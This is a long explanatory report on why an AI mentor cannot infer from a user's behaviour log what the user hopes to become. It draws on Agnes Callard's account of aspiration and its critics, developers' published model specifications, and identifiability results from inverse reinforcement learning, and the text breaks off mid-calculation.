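# Why observed behaviour cannot reveal who a person hopes to become

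## What an AI mentor would need to know about a person

An AI mentor is a proposed kind of AI system that would help one person, over months or years, to become who they hope to be. It would need some idea of what its user hopes for. A record of what the user does cannot supply this on its own, because two people can do the same things while hoping for quite different futures.

In *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without ever learning what is good about music. Jane wants the grade too, but she also wants to become someone who loves music for its own sake, and she would turn down any route to the grade that didn't help her do that. For now, she has to force herself through symphonies or promise herself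 chocolate if she listens a little longer, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall and appreciating what she hears. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class. Callard calls what Jane is doing aspiration, which means working to acquire a value that one so far grasps only in part.

We can add to Katsafanas's version the assumption that Jane and Brad do exactly the same work. They attend the same lectures, play the set recordings for the same number of minutes, hand in equally good essays and get the same marks. A system with only the course log has no basis for treating them differently, but they need different help. A short summary of the symphony, with the points an examiner is likely to ask about, serves Brad well. It could set Jane back if it lets her skip the listening that was going to change her.

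### User models and training signals

A user model is whatever a system represents about one person and uses to decide how to help them. It can be very crude. A saved note that the user is vegetarian, for example, is part of one. For a mentor, the most important entry is what the user wants. Jane's course log fits at least two possibilities: she wants a good grade, or she wants a good grade and also wants to come to love music.

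A training signal is the measured result that developers adjust a system to improve. Roughly, the system gives advice, something measurable follows (a grade, a thumbs-up, a return visit), and the developers change the system to make the kind of advice that scored well more likely. If the measure is the grade, advice that gets Brad an A counts as much as advice that gets Jane an A, even if Jane finishes the course still needing the chocolate. The system therefore gets no reward for telling the two students apart.

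A better measure would not fix this on its own, because what counts as success depends on which user model is right. Whether the student still listens to music by choice a year later is a reasonable measure for Jane, but a bad one for Brad, who never asked for a love of music. A system that scored itself this way would spend the term pestering him. If the user model is wrong, the measure of success will be wrong too, and the system can go on scoring well while helping someone towards a future they didn't want.

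### What "what Jane wants" can mean

"What a person wants" can mean four different things, and a system could build its user model on any of them. This report adds the podcast and the questionnaire below to Callard's case.

| Term | Meaning | In Jane's case |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | A preference that an observer attributes to someone because it explains their choices | On free evenings she plays a podcast and leaves the string quartet alone, so an observer concludes that she prefers podcasts |
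| Stated preference | A preference that someone reports | On the course questionnaire she writes that she wants a good grade |
| Ideal preference | What someone says they would ideally want, as against what they actually feel drawn to | She says that ideally she would want to spend the evening with the quartet, though it is the podcast that pulls her |
| Hoped-for self | The person, with partly different values, that someone wants to become | A Jane who puts the quartet on unprompted and needs no chocolate to finish it |

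The ideal preference comes closest to the hoped-for self and is easily mistaken for it, but Jane reports her ideals in terms of what she understands now. She may name the quartet because it is the only piece on the syllabus she can remember, and later find that she cares mostly about choral music. A person can also hold an ideal without hoping to reach it. If asked, Brad might agree that ideally he would love music too, but have no intention of doing anything about it.

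Even for ordinary errands, an assistant needs to know a person's attitude to risk as well as their preferences. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each choosing a restaurant for dinner. Both value a meal at restaurant A, a popular new place that takes no reservations, at more than twice a meal at restaurant B, a mediocre one where they are sure of a table. Both put their chance of getting into A at about 50%. If A is worth 5 and B is worth 2, for example, trying for A has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, against a certain 2 for B. Nate tries for A, but Kate books B because she would rather be safe. An assistant that knew only their preferences and the odds would treat them alike and choose wrongly for one of them.

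Brad and Jane are the reverse case of Nate and Kate. Nate and Kate have the same values but act differently, so the missing information shows up in their bookings. Because Brad and Jane act the same way while hoping for different things, nothing in the log shows that information is missing.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of building an agent that acts for somebody. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developers set or tightly limit, with a good outcome in mind. The same choice arises for values, and neither design looks right for Jane. A proxy would copy her preference for the podcast, and a tool would be built around its developers' idea of what a music student should care about. The human agents they use for comparison are financial advisers, lawyers and personal assistants, who mostly act for clients as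 those clients now are. The mentor would be taking on the job of a teacher, and a good teacher does something different.

### Records and tests

A passive record is a log of what someone did in situations that nobody arranged to learn about them. The logs of Jane's attendance, listening minutes, marks and evening podcasts are all passive records. Even a log of every keystroke someone made during a three-year degree would be a passive record.

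A mentor could offer both students notes that would secure the grade without any listening. As the case is described, Brad has every reason to take them, while Jane has a reason to refuse. The mentor would be making the offer because the two user models predict different responses to it, and a student's response would be evidence about which model is right.

Both the log and the response to the offer are behaviour, and a single entry from one could look just like an entry from the other. They differ in how the situation came about. A classmate might happen to offer Jane the same notes in week three, and her refusal would then be in the passive record, as informative as any test. But a passive record contains only situations that happened to arise, and these may never have included one in which Brad and Jane would act differently. Adding more of the same situations wouldn't help tell them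 apart. So when someone claims that behaviour does or doesn't reveal a hope, it helps to know whether they mean behaviour that a system merely logged or behaviour in a situation that somebody chose for the purpose.

### Why the question arises now

AI systems have begun to act for people as well as inform them. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a chatbot mainly supplies information that a person then uses to plan, so its effects depend on that person's own decisions. An agent that carries out complex actions with little supervision doesn't wait for those decisions, so if its model of the user is wrong, it acts on the mistake.

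Developers have already told their systems to attend to people's long-term aims. The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, asks the assistant to show "big-picture thinking" about a user's long-term goals. It also forbids the assistant to pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is in a difficult situation with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own.

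For longer jobs, OpenAI requires an agreed scope covering the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. One example is a business trip to London, with three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 spending limit and all bookings complete within 24 hours. Jane could not define her own project this way. She can say how many hours a week she has, but not what loving music will involve, so an assistant that sticks to what she can specify will end up working towards her grade.

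When a user gives no clue about their goals, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume those of an average, reasonable person, with a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and human flourishing. This default seems sensible enough, but it assigns Brad and Jane the same mild wish to grow, when one of them wants to grow more than that and the other less. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a later revision, on December 18, which added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

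*Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and it addresses a problem close to the mentor's. It asks Claude to look past a user's immediate desires to their "final goals", and to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It treats reliance as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. The situation changes if the person has expressed a wish to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest.

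In the case of the symphony summary, Brad would endorse relying on it and Jane would not, so the test gives the right answer for each student, provided that Claude knows which one it is helping. Anthropic also warns Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But a request for a summary doesn't look ambiguous, whichever student sends it. The phrase "on reflection" also leaves open whether the Jane who reflects is the one who still needs chocolate or the one who no longer does.

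These are statements of intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the texts describe. The wording is good evidence that developers want assistants to serve people's long-term aims, but it is no evidence that the assistants can tell what those aims are.

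Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes here in a personal capacity, takes the idea further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI advocate that bargains with other people's advocates over things like noise, traffic and building plans, so that neighbours can easily settle matters that now require regulation. To bargain well, the advocate has to know a great deal about its principal, the person it acts for: that she will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not a Sunday, for example, or would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her commute. It would learn this through long conversations, adjustable settings and continuous learning. It should also keep updating its model of her, because "an agent’s alignment should follow the principal’s own evolution."

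An agent that "follows" its principal updates its model only after she has changed, so it will bring Jane podcasts for as long as she prefers them. A mentor has to act on a change that hasn't happened yet. Perhaps Krier would count Jane's wish to change as part of her evolution, but the agent would then have to detect that wish, and the course log wouldn't help it do so.

Krier acknowledges that designing an agent aligned to its user, and producing evidence of that alignment, is "the hardest part". He doesn't think the problem needs a perfect solution, and he expects competition to solve much of it, since people will abandon agents that serve them badly. That is plausible for parking, where someone whose agent overpays can see it on the bill. Jane is in a worse position to judge whether a mentor is bringing her closer to music, because she would need the ear she is still trying to acquire.

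A more capable system would not solve this on its own. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, an essay for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Schrage (2026) argues that whether personal agents do people good depends on the "architecture of measurement and feedback" around the interaction, rather than on the agent's capability. He predicts that agents that draw out a person's assumptions, commitments and tradeoffs will feel slower at first but bring benefits over time. Whether or not he is right about that, his point about capability applies to Brad and Jane, because a more capable system with the same course log would still have two identical rows to work from.

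### The order of the task

Anyone building a user model must first decide what it should represent, because a current want, an idle ideal and a half-understood value that someone is working towards require different evidence. The mentor can then separate the parts of Jane's behaviour that would fit Brad equally well from those that would not. It can ask her about whatever her behaviour leaves open, though her trouble putting the aim into words limits how much her answers can reveal. It can also forecast who she is likely to become, but a sound prediction that Jane will drop music by spring is no reason to think she hopes to. The resulting model then needs a check that it could fail. Since a year of conversations with the mentor will have influenced who Jane is, the mentor must not be able to pass that check simply by having persuaded her to accept its view of her.

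## What a hope to acquire new values consists of

Jane suspects that a symphony has something worth hearing that she can't yet hear. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, argues that nothing Jane already wants can fully explain this kind of hope. But Katsafanas thinks fairly ordinary wants explain it well enough, as does Wolfson (2024) in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*. The dispute matters to a mentor because the more of Jane's hope her present wants explain, the more a mentor could learn about it from them.

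### A value that someone only partly grasps

One of Callard's examples is a man who is in Osaka for reasons unrelated to food and becomes interested in the exceptional food there. He has an inkling of a value, but he can't say what it is, because it lies in the pleasure of making distinctions he can't yet make. If he pursues it for years, he may look back and say both that this was what he was after all along and that he had little idea at the start of what was good about it. Callard thinks both can be true.

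She distinguishes this partial grasp from ordinary vagueness. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not know yet whether he wants a relaxing or an exciting one, but he knows he won't enjoy it if he still has work to do, so he finishes his work in the afternoon. He can act sensibly on the part he knows, and a few questions would settle the rest. OpenAI's example of the London trip works the same way.

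Jane's ignorance, by contrast, extends to her other choices. If someone asks her why she bought a bus pass, she will say that it gets her to the music class. If they then ask why she is taking the class, she will have to admit that she doesn't really know, so in a sense she doesn't know why she bought the bus pass either.

Jane acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which has two faces. The proximate face is what appeals to Jane as she is now, and it might be the grade, the chocolate or her teacher's approval. The distal face is the value of music itself, which only the person she becomes will fully see. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, Callard explains why simpler descriptions fail. If Jane said that she listens because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music that she lacks. If she said that she listens for the grade, she would be describing Brad. Giving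 both reasons side by side would describe a music lover who, oddly, is taking a music appreciation class. Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason, which is double because she is partway between the person she is and the person she is becoming.

### Ambition and self-cultivation

People often set out to change themselves without aspiring in this sense. An ambitious person has a large project that fits the values she already holds. For example, she might go to medical school because she wants a stable career. In a passage that Wolfson quotes, Callard allows that such a person can also be ignorant of how to overcome some obstacle, though the person knows why she wants to overcome it.

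Self-cultivation means working towards a preference whose worth one already appreciates. Callard's example is someone who joins a gym for her health and expects to acquire a taste for exercise. The taste will be new to her, but it serves her health, which she valued before she joined.

The philosopher Jean Hampton told the story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and made a lot of money on Wall Street. One day he realised that he might die without ever having gone to clown school, and he quit. Hampton offers this as a case of a man authoring himself. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn, since he had known what he wanted from the start. A mentor who saw only his employment record would have badly misjudged him, but unlike Jane, he could have corrected the mistake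 in one sentence.

Jane also cannot become a music lover by deciding that she ought to be one. Callard describes a feminist who is indifferent to a certain form of political activism and concludes from her other values that she ought to care about it. Her judgement about herself has changed, but she still does not care about the activism. Callard adds that judging that one ought to feel something does not even tend to produce the feeling.

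### Strawson's dilemma

Callard adapts her central puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who was attacking the idea of moral responsibility. Suppose Jane ends the year with a new love of music. That love either follows from values she held at the start or it doesn't.

A new value may follow from values the person already holds. Jane, for example, has always valued her friends, who spend their weekends at concerts, and she comes to value music because sharing it keeps her close to them. This may have taken her a lot of effort, and she may behave quite differently by the end. But she has only worked out what her care for her friends required, and in that sense her old values already included the new one.

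If Jane's love of music doesn't follow from the values she already had, then nothing in her explains why she came to love music rather than stamp collecting. It happened on a whim, by accident, or because somebody else brought it about, so she didn't cause the change herself.

It is hard to explain how people could create themselves by choosing between things that pull on them equally. Callard considers Jean-Paul Sartre's resistance fighter, who must choose between his mother and his country and decides to devote his life to his mother. If he already cared deeply about both, his choice created neither attachment, and if he cared little for her, the choice was arbitrary. Tracing his attachment to an earlier choice raises the same dilemma about that choice, and far enough back in his life there was no one yet who could choose.

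### The later self as the standard

Callard draws two requirements from the dilemma. The continuity requirement is that the standards for one self must depend in some way on the standards for the other, since otherwise the change would be random. The novelty requirement is that the later self must hold at least one value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements contradict each other only if the standards for the later self must depend on those for the earlier one.

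Most philosophers who write about shaping oneself assume that the earlier self binds the later one. Joseph Raz compares taking up a goal to making a promise. A father may have been wrong to promise his son fireworks, because they are dangerous, but having promised, he may now have a duty to provide them. Callard reverses this for aspiration, in which the present self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Jane cannot decide what a lover of music should care about, because she doesn't know. She is trying to live up to a later self who does know, and she hopes that self would approve of what she is doing now.

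Callard denies that the future causes the past here. Jane goes to the concert on Thursday because of what is in her head on Thursday. The later Jane supplies only the standard for judging whether going was a good step. Callard's best illustration is an aspirant who pinches herself to stay awake through a symphony. Pinching oneself is normally a sign of not appreciating the music. It counts as a response to the music's value only as a stage on the way to listening without the pinching, so we can't make sense of it without mentioning the later listener.

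If Jane gives up in the spring and permanently switches to podcasts, the standard is presumably still set by the person she was trying to become, not the podcast listener she became. That person never exists in this case, so a mentor can't simply wait a year and consult Jane.

If the value Jane is working towards doesn't follow from her present values, no user model can derive it from them, even with a complete list. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) makes the same point against internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons are those she could reach by reasoning correctly from her current desires. If a system recorded all of Jane's desires, removed the contradictions and worked out the implications, then on Callard's account it would have a model of a more consistent Jane who still needed chocolate to get through the slow movement.

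Callard qualifies this claim by writing that nobody can read an aspirant's target off her existing beliefs and desires unless they interpret those in relation to what comes after them. So Jane's daydream about the concert hall is evidence of her target, but only to someone who knows what such daydreams can grow into. A teacher who has watched many students come to love music might recognise that target. A system that only reasoned forward from the daydream would more likely conclude that Jane enjoys grand buildings.

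Callard argues for the reversal partly by elimination. She says that people do create themselves in this way and that no other account avoids the dilemma, so we should accept that a later self can set the standard for an earlier one. The argument is therefore only as strong as her case against the ordinary explanations, and her critics focus on that case.

### What Jane can't hand over to a mentor

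According to Callard, aspirants rely heavily on teachers, parents and friends who already love what the aspirants are struggling to love. She contrasts this with relying on a doctor. A patient doesn't know how to cure herself, but she knows that she wants the cure, and it doesn't matter to her if only the doctor has the medical knowledge. Jane, who is trying to love music, can't be sure that she even wants to love it until she does. She also can't leave the understanding of music to her mentor, because she set out to acquire that understanding herself.

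For the same reason, the help should decrease over time. Callard compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gradually replaces the helper's support with her own balance. At first Jane may need someone to tell her what to listen for in every movement. If she still needs that after two years, something has gone wrong, even if each session was excellent. A developer who scored a mentor by the number of return visits would be rewarding the mentor for this continued dependence.

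Callard also thinks that aspirants can't judge with authority whether they are doing well, so they must defer to others. Wolfson doubts that this is special to aspiration. Someone who learns about wine purely to climb socially must also let experts correct her, or she will embarrass herself. Conversely, the blind blues singer Paul Pena, who fell in love with Tuvan music, taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language. Wolfson suggests that the need for correction depends more on the activity than on the kind of hope behind it, which seems right. Callard's point about handing over still holds, since Pena could not have had somebody else love Tuvan music for him.

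Different kinds of help require different knowledge of the person being helped. In *Against Advice*, Callard distinguishes instructions, coaching and advice. Instructions tell someone how to reach a goal that serves some further purpose, such as getting to the library or putting toner in a printer, and a stranger can give them. Coaching changes how someone relates to a thing that is valuable in itself. The coach has to know the particular person, including her typical weaknesses, what she already does well and which nudges she could use, and that takes a shared history. Advice, in Callard's sense, is an attempt to get the effects of coaching from the impersonal contact that is enough for instructions. She thinks it is almost always empty. Her example is the novelist Margaret Atwood, who admitted in an interview that she doesn't write every day and then told aspiring writers to do so.

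In *A Conversation with Agnes Callard*, an August 2022 interview, Callard restates the distinction with "mentoring" in place of "coaching", and says she would call most advice between friends mentoring. The distinction depends on whether the helper knows you. By this test, an AI system that sends Brad the examiner's likely questions is giving him instructions, which requires very little knowledge of him. A list of ten ways to fall in love with classical music, sent to anyone who asks, is advice in Callard's bad sense. For an AI system trying to mentor Jane, a long record of her sessions is useful only if it shows how far she has got with music.

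There is little evidence for these claims. Callard argues mainly from her own experience with students, and in the interview she cites from memory a study in which school pupils who gave advice improved while those who received it did not. She also describes an exception. As a teenager she came across an image in Atwood's novel *Cat's Eye*, of a lonely girl who peels the skin from the soles of her feet, and it has helped her understand herself for almost thirty years. Atwood had never met her, so a person can sometimes get transformative help from someone who has no model of her at all, though Callard had to work out for herself what the image meant to her.

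### Katsafanas and the case for ordinary desires

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he doubts that this needs a new kind of reason. He begins with his own experience of running. He once hated it and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outside, clearing his mind and having a challenge, and he wanted to enjoy the running too. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as holding to his course despite the pain and controlling his fatigue. Eventually he came to love running itself.

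Callard argued that a single desire can explain only why someone tries to satisfy it, not why she tries to strengthen it. Katsafanas grants this, but questions why anyone would explain a project lasting months or years by a single desire. He had several desires that bore on running, which gave him enough reason to run on any given day, and his reasons changed and multiplied as he kept running. He thinks a music student's progress can be explained in the same way.

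Callard answers explanations of this type in her chapter. She agrees that one can explain each of an aspirant's actions separately. For example, an aspirant listened to the opera because she had promised herself a chocolate bar at the end. But on that account, the new value is just what the separate actions happen to add up to, and the aspirant was never aiming at it.

This doesn't fully explain the running case, because Katsafanas says he deliberately tried to make himself desire running for its own sake. Callard could ask why he wanted that. If it was for the fresh air and the clear head, he looks like the woman who joined the gym for her health, and his case is self-cultivation, at least at first. The pleasures he ended up with are harder to fit into that description, because they weren't among his original reasons and he found them only by running.

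Katsafanas's second objection is to the claim that Jane acts on one special reason with two faces. Reasons often combine in ways that are more than simple addition, and nobody finds this mysterious. A skilled athlete, for example, wants both difficulty and victory. He could get the first by putting rocks in his socks or the second by playing against children, but together the two wants lead him to seek an opponent who is strong but beatable. Katsafanas also doubts that a project as long as becoming a doctor has a single reason behind it. Explaining why a medical student gave a particular patient a particular injection takes much more than saying that she is trying to become a doctor.

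The athlete's case shows that Callard can't establish a new kind of reason merely from the fact that Jane's reasons don't add up. But the athlete fully understands both of his wants, while Jane understands the grade and is still finding out about the music. The rest of Callard's argument therefore depends on how much Jane knows.

Katsafanas disputes this in the third objection, pointing out that people rarely understand their goals fully. Someone arguing with a friend about who was at fault may be driven by old resentments he hasn't noticed, but he is still arguing intentionally. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that she can't explain why, and that she is trying to find out. She can also point to people she respects who love it. Katsafanas thinks this is plenty to act on, and he notes that Callard's aspirants always have such people to copy.

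Callard's contrast between a partial grasp and a vague goal is the closest the chapter comes to a reply, but it answers the example of the man planning his evening better than that of the man in the quarrel. The man in the quarrel is wrong about why he is arguing at all, which is not a matter of missing details. Unlike him, Jane knows she is missing something and is working to put it right, but she could tell a mentor this.

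### Wolfson and the missing interest

Wolfson thinks that Callard has noticed something real but describes it so strangely that explaining it requires an unusual theory. He asks whether a student who has to bribe and pinch herself to get through a symphony likes music at all. She seems to believe that music is valuable and to feel guilty about not enjoying it, but not to care whether the activity is music, stamp collecting or snail racing.

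Wolfson offers another version of the student. She once heard a piece that absorbed her, or one that baffled and intrigued her. Perhaps she then read a critic who had clearly heard more in it than she had. She takes the class to find out what else is there. When she can't face the homework, she may promise herself a treat, but mostly she reminds herself of what made her want to come. If someone asks why she is taking the class, she can say that music is new to her but something about it appeals, that she has been curious since she heard that piece, or that other people seem to get much more out of music than she does. He sees nothing inadequate in these answers, which give a learner's reasons that she already has.

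He argues that Callard starts from a partial grasp but then explains it as a combination of a reason that Jane fully has (the grade) and a reason that she doesn't have yet (the value of music), so the explanation no longer includes a partial grasp. He complains that understanding in Callard's account comes on like an electric bulb, when it ought to dawn gradually.

The charge that Callard leaves out interest altogether is too strong. She writes that people partly appreciate many values before they fully appreciate them, and that they feel inclined to appreciate some of them more. Her diner in Osaka starts with a spark of interest. But Wolfson is right that this interest plays little part in her explanation of what aspirants do. Her list of the ways music moves a beginner includes the teacher's approval, the pinching and an arrangement to meet a friend at the symphony so that the beginner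 won't back out and see a film. She also says that an aspirant's ignorance runs "all the way down", which is hard to reconcile with a partial grasp of anything.

A mentor also has to tell Wolfson's two students apart. Both could say they want to love music, but the curious one needs more of whatever intrigued her, while the guilty one may need to ask herself whether she cares about music or only about being the sort of person who does. Wolfson says he has pursued projects as the guilty student does, and sometimes realised partway through that he didn't care about any of it.

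### How much of the hope is there to find

If Katsafanas and Wolfson are right, Jane's hope consists of fairly ordinary things: a liking for one piece, curiosity, admiration for certain people and dissatisfaction with how little she hears. Callard imagines two women, Satisfied Sue and Aspiring Anne, who enjoy music equally, though only Anne aspires to appreciate it more. Wolfson replies that Anne's dissatisfaction is already part of what moves her, and she could describe it if a mentor asked. If Callard is right, the mentor could learn from the same answers that Anne is moving towards a new value, but its user model would have to leave open what she will come to value.

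On this last point the critics give Callard more support than they seem to intend. Suppose an assistant had a complete list of what Katsafanas liked about running in the early days. Hill walking would also have given him the air, the clear head and a fair amount of challenge, so the list alone would not have ruled it out. Nor would the list have included the pleasure of controlling his own fatigue. But he could have told the assistant that he wanted to enjoy running, and that would have been enough to rule out hill walking. The critics make a good case that a person's hope and its rough direction already exist in her, and that she can partly state them, but they do not show that anyone could work out the hope's full content in advance.

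Even the direction may be less clear to Jane than this suggests. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes someone who wants to like yoga and tells herself during the class that she feels relaxed. Callard holds that pretending to like yoga differs from trying to like it. Thomason agrees, but doubts that the person can always tell which she is doing, especially early on. Her friends may wonder whether she enjoys yoga or just thinks she ought to.

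How a person turns out doesn't always show what they had hoped to become, either. Thomason imagines getting up early to exercise because no other time is free, then waking early on other days too, and eventually finding that she has become a morning person. She values being one and can say why, but she never set out to become one. Similarly, Brad could come out of the music class loving string quartets without ever having hoped to.

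## Why the same record of behaviour fits different hopes

Suppose Jane's hope has at least a rough direction, as Callard and her critics all allow. A system with only the course log has to infer what she was after from what she did. Machine learning researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning, and they have worked out in some detail when it fails.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for each action an agent might take in each situation. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all rewards that make an observed policy the best available, and treated the size of this set as the main difficulty.

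*Learning from humans*, The Gradient's online introduction to the subject, explains that the rewards consistent with a person's behaviour always include a reward of zero for everything. If nothing Jane does is rewarded or penalised, going to class is as good as anything else she could do, so her attendance is rational. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. That rules out zero, but it doesn't distinguish Brad from Jane, because wanting a good grade and wanting to love music can both make going to class much better than staying in bed.

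Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every number in Jane's reward, or adding ten to each, doesn't change how she ranks her options. The ambiguity matters when different rewards rank options differently but lead to the same behaviour in the setting where we observed her. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this experimental unidentifiability.

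### Liking the class and liking where it leads

Exactly how much a policy leaves open is the subject of a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Their agent usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, with a known amount of randomness, λ. Write π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in situation s, T(s′|s,a) for the probability that this leads to situation s′, and γ for the weight it gives to the future. Then for any function v at all, which assigns one number to each situation, the reward

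f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π. The number v(s) is what the agent expects to get in total from situation s onwards, and the observer can set it to anything.

Some invented numbers show what this means for a student. Suppose she goes to class 90% of the time and stays at home 10% of the time, and that λ is 1. The logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2, so the theorem requires that

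(how much more she likes class than home) + (how much more she values where class leads) = 2.2.

A student who attends 90% of the lectures may like them by 2.2 and not care where they lead, or she may dislike them by 1 and value where they lead at 3.2, which gives the same total. Brad and Jane probably both dislike the lectures and value where they lead. For Brad, the 3.2 is all for the grade, while for Jane it is partly for the grade and partly for music.

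Watching for longer would not help. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, the reward consists of twenty numbers. The probability of going to class fixes the probability of staying at home, so the policy provides only ten numbers, which leaves ten free.

Cao and colleagues point out that many existing methods avoid this problem by implicitly treating the agent as myopic, interested only in the immediate reward. Under that assumption, Jane's attendance would be evidence that she enjoys the lectures, even though she attends for the chocolate that comes later.

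The mistake doesn't matter if a system only has to predict whether Jane will come next Thursday, because every one of these rewards gives the right answer, 90%. It matters once the situation changes, which happens every time a mentor offers help, because the rewards then give different predictions.

### The planner as a second unknown

So far the observer has known how the agent gets from its reward to its actions, but nobody knows this about a real person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats it as a second unknown, called the planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, bad habits and biases. If the observed policy is π, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is a possible explanation.

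The table applies this to a single decision about whether to go to class. The numbers are invented.

| Planner | Reward for going | Reward for staying at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | She goes |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | She goes |
| Indifferent: goes whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She goes |

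The same trick works for any policy. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats every reward as if it had the other sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If −p is given the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every explanation of Jane's behaviour, there is another that fits equally well in which she wants the exact opposite. The indifferent planner creates even more ambiguity, because it returns π for every reward, which makes every possible reward compatible with what she did.

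This remains true even if the observer has far more than a course log. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. They also show that an assistant that doesn't know her reward could serve her badly. Whatever it does on her behalf, it falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward she might have.

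Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the anti-rational student, who longs to stay at home and always does what she wants least, however absurd she seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both planner and reward. By that measure, the anti-rational explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true one.

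The indifferent explanation does even better, because it is close to the shortest explanation that fits. It consists of little more than the shortest description of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that description. Any program that writes out a fitting planner and reward can be made to write out the policy by adding one short step, which runs the planner on the reward.

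The true explanation is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. A faithful planner would have to include a person's biases in detail, while the indifferent planner includes none. For example, people will offer different prices for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also has a technical limit, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

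The anti-rational student is a far-fetched case, but two ordinary explanations can also fit the same behaviour. Jane plays podcasts on her free evenings. She may simply prefer podcasts, or she may want to hear the quartet and be bad at getting started. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) gives the case of a smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing. A system that assumed he was rational might conclude that he truly prefers to smoke.

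An observer who doesn't know what a person believes may also be unable to infer her aims. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win big, in which case she expects to lose because he seems so confident. Her call is rational under either explanation, even though the two possible rewards are exact opposites.

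If Alice were a computer program, we might settle the matter by reading her code, provided the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean. With a human Alice, we would watch how she played when she knew what Bob held. That usually works, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants, but no amount of observation could have supplied them all.

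### The hoped-for reward as a third unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two unknowns. This report adds a third, the hoped-for reward H, which is what Jane would care about if she became who she hopes to be. Her behaviour now depends on p(R, H), since she may act partly on what she wants and partly on what she hopes to want.

Suppose the earlier problem were solved and the system knew both p and R. It still could not choose between two hopes, H and H′, if p(R, H) and p(R, H′) gave the same action in every situation on record. This could happen because the hope and the present want lead to the same action, as when Jane would go to class for either the grade or the music. It could also happen because the hope has not yet affected anything she does. The investment banker who left for clown school may have had the wish for years before it affected his employment record.

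H would stay hidden even if hoping to love music were just one more thing that Jane wants now, as Katsafanas would probably say. The hope would then belong to R instead of being a separate unknown. It would be part of the 3.2 that a student attaches to where the class leads, and the log doesn't show how to divide that number. And if Callard is right, the system couldn't calculate H from Jane's present wants anyway.

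This record doesn't even shift the probabilities that a real system would work with, although a record that can't settle a question sometimes can. Suppose 30% of the students in the class are aspirants like Jane and the rest are grade-seekers like Brad, so before looking at the log the system gives each student a probability of 0.3 of being an aspirant. Suppose also that students of both kinds attend each class with probability 0.9, independently from week to week, and that one student attends twelve classes in a row.

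An aspirant would do this with probability 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and so would a grade-seeker. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if she is an aspirant divided by its probability if she is not, is 0.28/0.28 = 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

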